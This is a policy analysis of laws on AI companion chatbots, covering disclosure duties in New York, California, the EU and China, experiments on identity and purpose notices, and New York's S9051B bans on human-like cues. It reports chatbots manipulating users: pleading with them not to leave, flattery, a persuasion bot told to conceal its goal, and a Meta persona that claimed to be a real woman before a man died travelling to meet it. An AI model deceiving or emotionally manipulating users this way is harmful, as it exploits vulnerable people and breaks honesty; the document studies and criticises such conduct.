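Before the proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that existing law already covers manipulative design and needs better enforcement. The analysis of the companion's message partly supports this, since repeated pleading at cancellation could already be an aggressive practice. But existing law has not stopped dark patterns from spreading. BEUC cites a study the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, by the Brussels think tank EPC, blames enforcement that is too slow and complicated. A blacklist makes enforcement simpler, so the industry's demand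 for better enforcement also supports that part of the proposal.

The industry group CCIA Europe warns in Peters (2026), *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, that chatbots would fall under data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities at once, and that companies might have to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable. The overlap is real, since a companion that remembers a user's grief and pleads with him to stay could concern all three authorities. The objection to monitoring is weaker for companions than for online shops, because many companions already store what users confide. A company could also remove the pleading from every user's cancellation screen, which would let it comply without identifying who is vulnerable.

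## Requiring disclosure

Consumer law covers only the human-like cues that mislead or pressure people, so a warm voice or an affectionate greeting will usually stay lawful. If legislators still want to regulate such cues, the mildest option is to require companies to inform users. Its effect depends on whether users learn anything from the disclosure. The main laws so far require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which most users already know.

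### Four things a company could disclose

Suppose a companion chatbot called Mia greets a returning user with "I missed you". An identity notice would state that Mia is an AI. A feelings notice would add that the software didn't miss anyone. A purpose notice would disclose that the company uses the greeting because it brings people back. The company could also publish its test results, such as how much longer people stayed after seeing the greeting.

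California, New York, the EU and China all require an identity notice in at least some situations, but none of their main disclosure rules requires the other three kinds of disclosure.

An earlier New York bill, published by the State Senate, would have required a notice in capital letters ending "IT IS UNABLE TO FEEL HUMAN EMOTION". The enacted law leaves out this wording, although Higley (2026) attributes it to the law in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, an interview published by Michigan State University. North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would go further, according to Frei and Sparzynski (2025) in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*. Companies would have to state that a companion is a statistical model that mimics conversation and doesn't experience emotions such as love, and users would have to confirm that they understood.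 A separate New York bill, S9051B, passed both houses of the legislature, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. It would bar companions from deceiving minors about being non-sentient, but this provision wouldn't require companions to disclose it.

The nearest model for a purpose notice is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main logic of the targeting.

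Requiring companies to disclose test results would go even further beyond current law. From July 2027, California will require AI companion companies to report each year on crisis referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The statute limits the report to those items, so it won't show whether a company tested an emotional message. Chinese companies must give regulators a safety assessment that covers, among other things, users' ages and how long they use the service, but users have no right to see it.

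Another option is a general warning. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A9317* (2025) would require a notice that a companion chatbot can "foster dependency" and carries a psychological risk. The wording would be the same for every product, whether or not its maker had found any such effect. The notice would appear on the website, which people who use only the app may never visit.

### The duties now in force

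| Law | What the notice must convey | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law § 1702 (since November 2025) | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | Customer-service bots; tools for work or research |
| California, SB 243 (since January 2026) | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | For adults, only if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder at least every three hours that also suggests a break | Customer-service and work bots; limited video-game characters; simple voice assistants |
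| EU, AI Act, Article 50(1) (since 2 August 2026) | The user is interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction at the latest | Cases where this is obvious; some law-enforcement systems |
| China, interim measures, Article 18 (since 15 July 2026) | The user is interacting with AI and not a real person | During use, with extra reminders for users who show signs of dependence | Services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer service and work assistants |

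New York's rule is the simplest. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) contains no exception for users who already know they are talking to an AI, and lets the company give the notice in speech or writing. It is less clear when the three-hour reminder is due, because the law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out. For example, someone who talks for two hours, has dinner and talks for two more may or may not be due a reminder. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

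California doesn't require a companion chatbot to tell adults that it is an AI if no reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the act doesn't explain how to apply this reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies give the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), people injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act also requires a general notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

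EU companies face larger fines, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Much of the practical detail comes from guidelines whose content the Commission approved in July. These guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

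In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) accepts a single prominent notice for most products but says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, products for children or people in distress, and products that give health or financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks or seems confused.

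Frei and Sparzynski feared that well-known products such as ChatGPT would escape the disclosure duty because everyone knows they are AI. The guidelines largely prevent this by limiting the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". They also rule it out for products open to the general public if children or other vulnerable people might find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI, so a companion app could hardly rely on it.

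China is the only one of the four to link extra reminders to how a person uses the product. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display pop-ups stating that the content is AI-generated. According to its summary, the company must also remind these users of the time they have spent for every two consecutive hours of use. This targets the people lawmakers worry about most, but a company can recognise dependence only by monitoring usage or conversations. The maximum fine is about $30,000, but the authorities can also suspend a service.

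Timed reminders will reach very few ordinary users. Participants in the 28-day ChatGPT trial used it for about five minutes a day on average, so a three-hour reminder would almost never have appeared. The people who see one are the heaviest users, and researchers know least about how this group reacts.

### When an identity notice changes behaviour

Early evidence suggested that disclosure could sharply reduce a bot's sales. In 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A bot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a bot. The truck drivers in the later freight experiment reacted less strongly. Disclosure lowered responses but didn't detectably lower interest in the load. Both experiments took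 place by telephone, where a synthetic voice can pass for a person, so at least some people learned from the disclosure that they were talking to a bot.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in typed chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 began to apply. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of one of 60 policy issues on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

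| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15), and the label didn't meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People noticed the label, and 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, since 98–99% of people said they had been talking to an AI even without a label.

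That leaves 1–2% who did not. Some of them probably answered carelessly, but 1% of a billion chatbot users would still be ten million people. An identity notice is worth having for their sake, and it costs little to add. But it can't help people in general avoid over-reliance or adjust their trust, which is what the Commission hopes it will do.

Labels on written messages have given similar results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy message that was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Calling the AI an "expert" may have reduced any prejudice against it, but the plainer label in the British experiment did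 no better.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes several experiments in which labels did matter. People liked AI-written vaccine messages less when they knew the source, and judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human. People can dislike a message and still change their minds because of it, so these ratings don't contradict the results on opinions. A study of legal advice in the survey is harder to reconcile with those results. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source of each. An identity notice may therefore matter more when people would otherwise assume that a qualified person is advising them.

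### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

Showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They didn't leave sooner, though everyone had to complete at least two exchanges. The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues.

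An ordinary purpose notice would probably have less effect than the one tested. Participants read that the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal, and few companies would have anything so damning to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of this admission from that of the rest of the notice. They also measured opinions immediately after a single chat, when people who had just read a warning may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had swayed them. A chatbot that argues for a policy also has a clear aim, whereas a company can describe almost any emotional cue as an effort to make its product "more supportive". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that a purpose notice depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

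Test results would be harder to disguise. An inspector could check a claim such as "Users who saw this greeting stayed 12% longer" against the company's records, and the claim would be informative even if the model learned the greeting in training and nobody chose it.

### Why attachment survives an identity notice

Most people who grow attached to a chatbot know it is an AI. Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues knew this, and the friendly versions still increased separation distress. In the 28-day trial, people knew they were using ChatGPT. Outside the laboratory, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found users who felt their chats were emotionally significant even though they knew the chats were artificial. One wrote that a chatbot was sometimes "the only place where it feels like someone is there".

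These findings show that knowing a product is an AI doesn't prevent attachment. Reminders might still help, because someone can know a fact without having it in mind. Neither trial compared people who received reminders with people who didn't, so the findings don't rule this out.

A feelings notice could tell people more than an identity notice, which doesn't address whether AI is conscious. The friendly versions in the four-week trial made people more inclined to believe that it really is. In the most similar test so far, adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that explained that AI has no feelings. That chatbot was also less warm in other ways, so Kim and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the explanation.

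### The case against reminders, and the reply

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They cite evidence that attached users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and argue that people often confide in one because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding deepens attachment. Frei and Sparzynski make a similar point about socially anxious users.

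Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry more about people who have nobody else. Some users take comfort in an AI companion but are sad that it isn't a person, and reminding them of this may make them feel more alone. They fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports the reminders, accepts that users know they are talking to AI. He argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that they still start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts this. On this view, reminders may help more by interrupting users than by informing them.

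Some users also lose track of what is real. In *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning (2026) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments after a stroke. A Meta chatbot persona repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He set out to meet it, fell on the way and died of his injuries. A banner is weak protection if the persona contradicts it, so in such cases the duty to answer truthfully may matter more than a reminder every three hours.

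Neither side can cite a trial of reminders. The critics' claims are also hard to reconcile. If attached users already have in mind that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder should have little effect, good or bad. But if a reminder can make them confide more or feel lonelier, it might also weaken the attachment in others. The danger to isolated users is plausible enough to justify testing reminders on willing adults before extending them, but it isn't a reason to drop the notice at the start of a conversation, when users haven't yet begun to confide.

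The disagreement matters most for deciding when to show reminders. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider requiring periodic reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm when a lonely user is seeking support, and want researchers to find out when to pause them. China's pop-ups for dependent users follow Frei and Sparzynski's approach without evidence that it is safe.

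Frequent reminders may also stop working. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested on-screen warnings about risky chatbot replies, cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they are repeated. It recommends limiting redundant warnings and saving interruptions for serious concerns. The Commission's guidelines mention the same problem. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS advises repeating the notice several times during use. This advice is therefore questionable for ordinary products.

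### A notice for one cue

A notice about a particular cue can combine the three kinds of information that present laws leave out. For Mia's greeting, it might read:

> Software wrote "I missed you", but it does not miss anyone. We keep this greeting because it brings people back. In our test, people who saw it spent 12% more time in the app.

The 12% figure is invented; a real notice would give the company's own result. The notice should appear outside the chat so that it doesn't seem to come from Mia, and it should not call Mia "she". The company could show the full notice the first time the greeting appears and then put it behind a small icon, so that users are less likely to start ignoring it.

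The second sentence might hurt a lonely user, which is one reason to test the notice before requiring it. A regulator could ask companies to assign consenting adult users at random to five groups:

1. the greeting, with an identity notice at the start only;
2. the greeting, with the identity notice repeated;
3. the greeting, with the cue-specific notice;
4. the greeting, with an equally long message about something neutral, such as text size;
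5. no greeting.

Groups 2, 3 and 4 should see their messages at the same moments. If the repeated identity notice works no better than the message about text size, any benefit comes from the interruption, as Bores's argument implies. Comparing the cue-specific notice with no greeting shows how much of the cue's effect remains after disclosure.

The trial should last at least four weeks, like the one by Kirk and colleagues, because attachment can take that long to show. It should record how long people stay, whether they stay longer than they want to, how much they spend, how attached they feel, and how lonely or upset they are just after a notice. To detect an effect of d = 0.15, the limit in the British experiment, it would need about 700 people per group (15.7 / 0.15²), or 3,500 in all. Large companion apps could easily recruit that many.

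*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a way to check understanding. Its participants talked to a manipulative AI agent, some of them with on-screen notes that exposed its tactics. They rated its advice, learned its true objective, and then rated the advice again. A trial of the greeting could similarly ask everyone to rate the app before and after seeing the company's full test results. If people who had seen the notice barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot, the first group had already learned what they needed to know from the notice.

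No trial of this size could rule out rare but serious harm. Even if none of the 700 people who saw the notice had a crisis, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 230 (3/700, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). The researchers should therefore offer support and set rules for stopping early. If a regulator then requires the notice, it should introduce it in stages and monitor complaints and crisis referrals.

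The regulator should decide in advance what result would justify requiring a notice. The result would be good enough if people understand the notice and it reduces unwanted use without noticeably adding to distress. If people understand the notice but still stay just as long against their own wishes, while those who never saw the greeting leave when they want to, the regulator has evidence for restricting the greeting instead.

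## Restricting or banning cues

New York and China have already restricted some human-like cues without waiting for trials of better notices. New York's law lists things a chatbot may not say to a minor, so a developer can check a message against the list. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, but its rules for all users depend mostly on how a service affects those users.

### Who New York's law covers

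Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the bill's sponsor developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The state Assembly passed it unanimously, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*.

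The signed text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems "covered AI companions", but on a plain reading the definition includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. No court or regulation has confirmed this reading yet, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes. Including general-purpose assistants fits the evidence that British adults used them for companionship far more often than dedicated apps.

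The law exempts customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally, but it has no exemption for education.

A company may not offer the listed features to anyone it knows is under 18, or to any user whose age it has not checked. In effect, only adults who pass an age check can use the features in New York. A company that doesn't want to check ages can still offer all its users a chatbot without them.

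Until the attorney general's rules are in place, the law sets the conditions for the age check. A company can take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

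The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define whether one violation means one message, one user or one feature. If a court counted each affected minor as one violation, a feature that reached 1,000 minors could cost a company $25 million. Users can't sue under the law. An earlier version would have let them claim punitive damages, and The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, included this among its objections in the memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

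The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in the signed text and by LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), ABC News (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026) and Yanes (*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). Bot Mutiny mentions an unnamed news report that gave 1 June 2027, and suggests that the governor's approval memo might change the date. Such memos sometimes record an agreement to amend a law later, but the date in the text applies until the legislature passes an amendment, so companies should prepare for January.

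### The clauses on human-like cues

Clause (a) bars outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions. "I missed you" clearly breaks it, and "I'm so glad you asked" probably does too. The clause covers real and fictional characters, so an app in which Abraham Lincoln answers children's history questions could be unlawful. Clause (a) doesn't mention voices, faces or names. But the law applies to spoken chatbots and counts images, video and audio as AI output, so the attorney general could argue that a realistic talking face or a scripted "um" suggests that the chatbot is human.

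Clause (g) bars features that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". This test is easier to meet than the FTC's because an output only needs a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

Clause (b) bars a chatbot from stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that it is an authority figure. "I'm your girlfriend" is an obvious violation, and "we've been through so much together" implies a relationship without naming one. The clause could also apply to a homework app that calls itself "your tutor".

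Under clause (c), a chatbot may not present anything as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them. If a child asks which of two novels the chatbot prefers, it can describe how they differ but can't pick a favourite. The clause also bars "Please don't leave me", which is an emotional appeal, but it may not cover the curiosity hook from the farewell experiment ("one more thing"), which is neither an opinion nor clearly an emotional appeal. Clause (k) doesn't fill this gap, because it bars engagement-optimising outputs only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

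Clause (d) bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. It could apply to "Great question!", to exaggerated praise for a weak essay, or to agreement with a false belief, and these carry very different risks.

Clause (e) bars unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot that has just explained fractions may not ask whether the user has been feeling lonely. The rule is less clear when a teenager writes "nothing matters any more" in the middle of her homework, though asking whether she is safe is arguably a direct response. The attorney general should confirm this early, because otherwise cautious developers may train their chatbots to ignore such remarks.

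Clause (f) restricts memory. A chatbot may not use information about the user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if the user shared it more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. The second condition makes the clause much stricter than a twelve-hour limit alone. A teenager who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have started a new session, so the chatbot could no longer use what she had told it about her parents' divorce. It also could not use yesterday's mention of a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe today. The clause covers only what the user has told the company, so it might not apply to a profile bought from a data broker.

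The law also provides no transition for existing users. Some teenagers will find in January that their companion no longer recalls their personal history or claims to be their friend. A company could reduce their distress by warning them in December.

Clause (h) lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. This power could cover the curiosity hook, which imitates a person who has more to say. The remaining clauses concern harmful content, such as encouragement of suicide, secrecy from adults, and sexual material.

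An earlier version of the bill also banned "I", "my" and "me". Lawmakers were right to drop that ban, because the pronoun had hardly any effect in the experiment that tested it.

### How well the evidence supports each clause

| Clause | Cue | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (g) | Claims to be human or to feel | Raised attachment in a four-week trial, but only as part of a friendly bundle | Moderate |
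| (b) | Claimed relationships | The same bundle | Moderate |
| (c) | Personal opinions | No trial has isolated them | Very weak |
| (c) | Emotional appeals | Pleading delayed people who wanted to leave a chat or switch off a robot | Good for short delays |
| (d) | Flattery | Models trained to be warm made more mistakes and agreed more with false beliefs | Good for accuracy, weak for attachment |
| (e) | Unprompted questions about feelings | Personal conversations raised reliance, but nobody tested who should start them | Indirect |
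| (f) | Older personal information | Memory had little effect on attachment but made some models more flattering | Weak, apart from privacy |

Clause (c) combines a ban on emotional appeals, one of the best-supported restrictions, with a ban on opinions, one of the least supported. A state that copies the law could keep the former and drop the latter, at least until someone tests whether statements such as "I prefer the second novel" do any harm.

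Most of these trials studied adults, while the law protects minors, and the few experiments with children and adolescents can't show whether these cues cause attachment. Lawmakers may reasonably act before they have better evidence, but they should not present the adult figures as estimates of what the law will achieve.

Researchers could study the law's effects by surveying teenagers in New York and nearby states before and after 1 January, asking about attachment, loneliness, homework and how often they use chatbots. They would need to collect the first answers this month. If companies apply New York's rules across the country, comparing states would no longer work, but researchers could still compare answers over time.

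### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research unless these involve such interaction.

An AI maths tutor in China can therefore discuss football with a pupil and stay exempt, provided it doesn't become a companion, whereas a product in New York could lose its exemption for being able to discuss football. China's test is more lenient towards educational products, but it leaves the status of general-purpose assistants unclear, because the same product may be a work tool for one person and a confidant for another. The Measures probably don't reach providers outside China, according to Latham & Watkins.

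For users of any age, Article 8 bans pandering that makes them emotionally dependent or addicted and harms their real relationships. It also bans psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 10 forbids companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service.

These rules don't ban any particular cue for adults, so a virtual girlfriend can still tell a grown man that she missed him. This keeps harmless warmth legal but gives the authorities more to prove. As worded, the rule on pandering seems to require damage to real relationships as well as dependence. In the four-week British trial, friendly models increased attachment but did not detectably change people's social health, so an ordinary friendly chatbot might not break this rule.

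The rules for minors are more concrete. Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other simulated intimate relationships for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. The rules apparently still allow a chatbot to tell a 15-year-old that it is happy to see her, which New York forbids.

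China has the better rule on ending conversations. Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and it may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The rule covers attempts to keep users by arousing their curiosity as well as by pleading, and it protects adults too. It is also easy to apply, because an inspector only has to ask to leave and check whether the service stops.

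In addition to the reminders described in the previous section, companies must be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but it requires the company to collect contact details and monitor intimate conversations for signs of crisis.

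The final rules differ considerably from the draft of December 2025.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a service that imitates a person | Continuing emotional interaction only, with listed exclusions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Intimate relationships banned; consent needed for other services only under 14 |
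| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings instead |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect users' behaviour | No separate ban |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Withdrawing features | Users must be told | Notice required when the service itself ends |
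| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final version is therefore stricter about romance for minors and looser almost everywhere else. The draft's ban on false promises might have covered "I'll always be here for you". If so, it would have been the draft's most direct restriction on a human-like cue for adults. The change on withdrawn features matters because users have grieved when a companion lost its personality while the app kept running.

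Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* lists a ban on imitating older users' relatives among the draft's special protections. The ban was blunt, but it addressed a real danger. A lonely widow might find comfort in a chatbot that talks like her son, and she might also send it money. The general ban on manipulation still applies, but only if the company leads her into a bad decision.

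The maximum fine is only slightly higher than the penalty for a single violation in New York. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), expects the rules to push companies away from immersive products that keep users hooked. Fines of this size won't do that, but the power to shut a service down might. App stores must also refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

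China may also introduce more rules on human-like faces and bodies. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe draft rules on digital virtual humans and a new set of standards for humanoid robots, both from this year.

### Other bans and proposals

Twelve US states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, according to LaCasse. California's first law, SB 243, relies mainly on disclosure and crisis procedures. Its second, signed in September 2026, goes further. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, told LaCasse that the new law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children and requires safety assessments, testing, independent audits and more parental controls. It therefore covers the cues in New York's law only when they are manipulative. New York's list gives developers clearer instructions from the start, but California's audits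 are more likely to produce the missing evidence on minors.

New York's Safe by Design Act requires social media, gaming and messaging platforms to turn AI companion features off by default for users they know are minors, also from 1 January 2027, according to Ungovr's *New York* (2026). Parents can approve weaker settings under that act, but S9051B has no exception for parental consent. Lawmakers also passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys for children while a task force studies how the toys affect development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Toys can combine a voice, a body and a memory, and a moratorium lets lawmakers act without first deciding which of these cues is responsible for any effects.

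Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Congress in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. It defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Teenagers could still use assistants that don't fit this definition. Their access to a product would therefore depend on its human-like cues, and a company could keep its young users by removing enough of those cues.

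In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament also called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. An age limit is simpler to write than a list of banned sentences, but it does not restrict the cues shown to users over the limit, such as 17-year-olds.

### Overbreadth and lost educational uses

The Business Council argues that S9051B covers far more than companions, including tutoring tools, reading apps, language courses and shopping assistants. It warns that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, and that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most. The council's memo addresses an earlier version of the bill, but the final bill's definition is nearly the same.

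Some of its examples are unconvincing. It claims that the clause on emotions would cover "How can I help you today?", which doesn't ask about feelings. A tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer" could say "That answer is correct" instead, and the pupil would lose little. The law restricts features and doesn't ban minors from using chatbots.

The memory clause is a bigger problem for education. If a pupil told a reading app that she has dyslexia, the app could not use that information in the next lesson, because it concerns her health or is at least personal. The clause could block accessibility settings in the same way. Lawmakers could fix this with an exception for facts that a user or parent has deliberately saved for a stated purpose, such as adapting lessons.

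Companies may also find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build a plainer version for them. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, before any law required it to. The month before, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill because he feared its broad restrictions on companion chatbots could amount to a total ban for minors. The Business Council's warning will have been right if tutoring companies leave New York in January, even though the law doesn't order them to.

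The Business Council also wants a company to escape liability if its chatbot clearly discloses that it is an AI. This would defeat the purpose of the clauses on relationships and emotional appeals, because people grow attached to chatbots they know are artificial. The Council is more reasonable when it complains that companies get no chance to correct a mistake before they face a penalty. The attorney general could address this by warning companies first in unclear cases, while acting at once against sexual content or encouragement of suicide.

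### Vague terms

Gluck says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Flattery is the hardest term to apply. A ban on all praise would make chatbots worse teachers, but a ban on only obvious lies would still allow a chatbot to call every poem promising.

The attorney general could define flattery as praise or agreement that depends on who is asking and not on the quality of the work. If a chatbot calls an essay excellent when a pupil says she wrote it, and mediocre when she says a classmate did, the first answer is flattery. This definition would allow deserved praise and target the fault that researchers have measured. It would miss a chatbot that overpraises everyone equally, so the rule should also cover agreement with plainly false statements.

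"Matters personal to the user" needs similar treatment, since a favourite football team and a family's immigration status are personal in very different senses. Until there are rules, companies will have to guess, and large companies can withstand the consequences of a wrong guess more easily than small ones.

### Age checks on adults

Adults in New York will have to pass an age check to keep an AI companion's human-like features. The Business Council objects that this makes companies collect sensitive data about everyone. It also argues that the law contradicts itself by defining a minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18 while requiring a check on every user who gets these features. But the two rules work together, because without the required check a company could avoid the law by never asking users their age.

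California's SB 243 applies its special rules for minors only when the company knows that a user is a minor. This spares adults an age check, but it gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

The deletion rule and the choice of methods reduce but do not remove the privacy risk in New York. A company that estimates age from a photo of the user's face will misjudge the age of some 17-year-olds and some 19-year-olds. Adults who refuse the check or are mistaken for minors will get the plain version. For most people that is a minor nuisance, but an adult who has talked to the same companion for two years could find that it no longer remembers her illness. Companies should let existing users check their age well before the deadline and correct wrong results quickly.

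Age checks also raise a constitutional question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify users' ages, but that law restricted sexual material that minors have no right to see. A chatbot's opinion of a novel isn't that kind of material, so the ruling helps New York less than it might seem to.

### Free speech

Opponents of S9051B could argue that it violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with its characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of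 the claims go ahead and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling partly favored the company. Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

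The argument for treating a model's output as speech is that developers shape it and users read it as they would any other text. The objection is that no person chose to express a particular sentence. This objection is weaker for a scripted message such as "Please don't go", which a company has written or tested, than for a remark the model produced by itself. The deliberate manipulation that regulators most want to stop may therefore be easier to defend as speech, although a state has more power to restrict speech that misleads customers.

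If courts treat the output as speech, the quality of the evidence will matter a great deal. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. New York can cite randomised trials, which are stronger evidence. But a court could object that these trials studied adults, tested several cues at once, and found modest effects.

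The ban on personal opinions is the clause most vulnerable to a court challenge, because it singles out a kind of expression and has almost no evidence behind it. The ban on false claims to be human is less vulnerable, because such a claim by a commercial product resembles deceptive advertising, which states may ban. S9051B provides that the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes down one clause.

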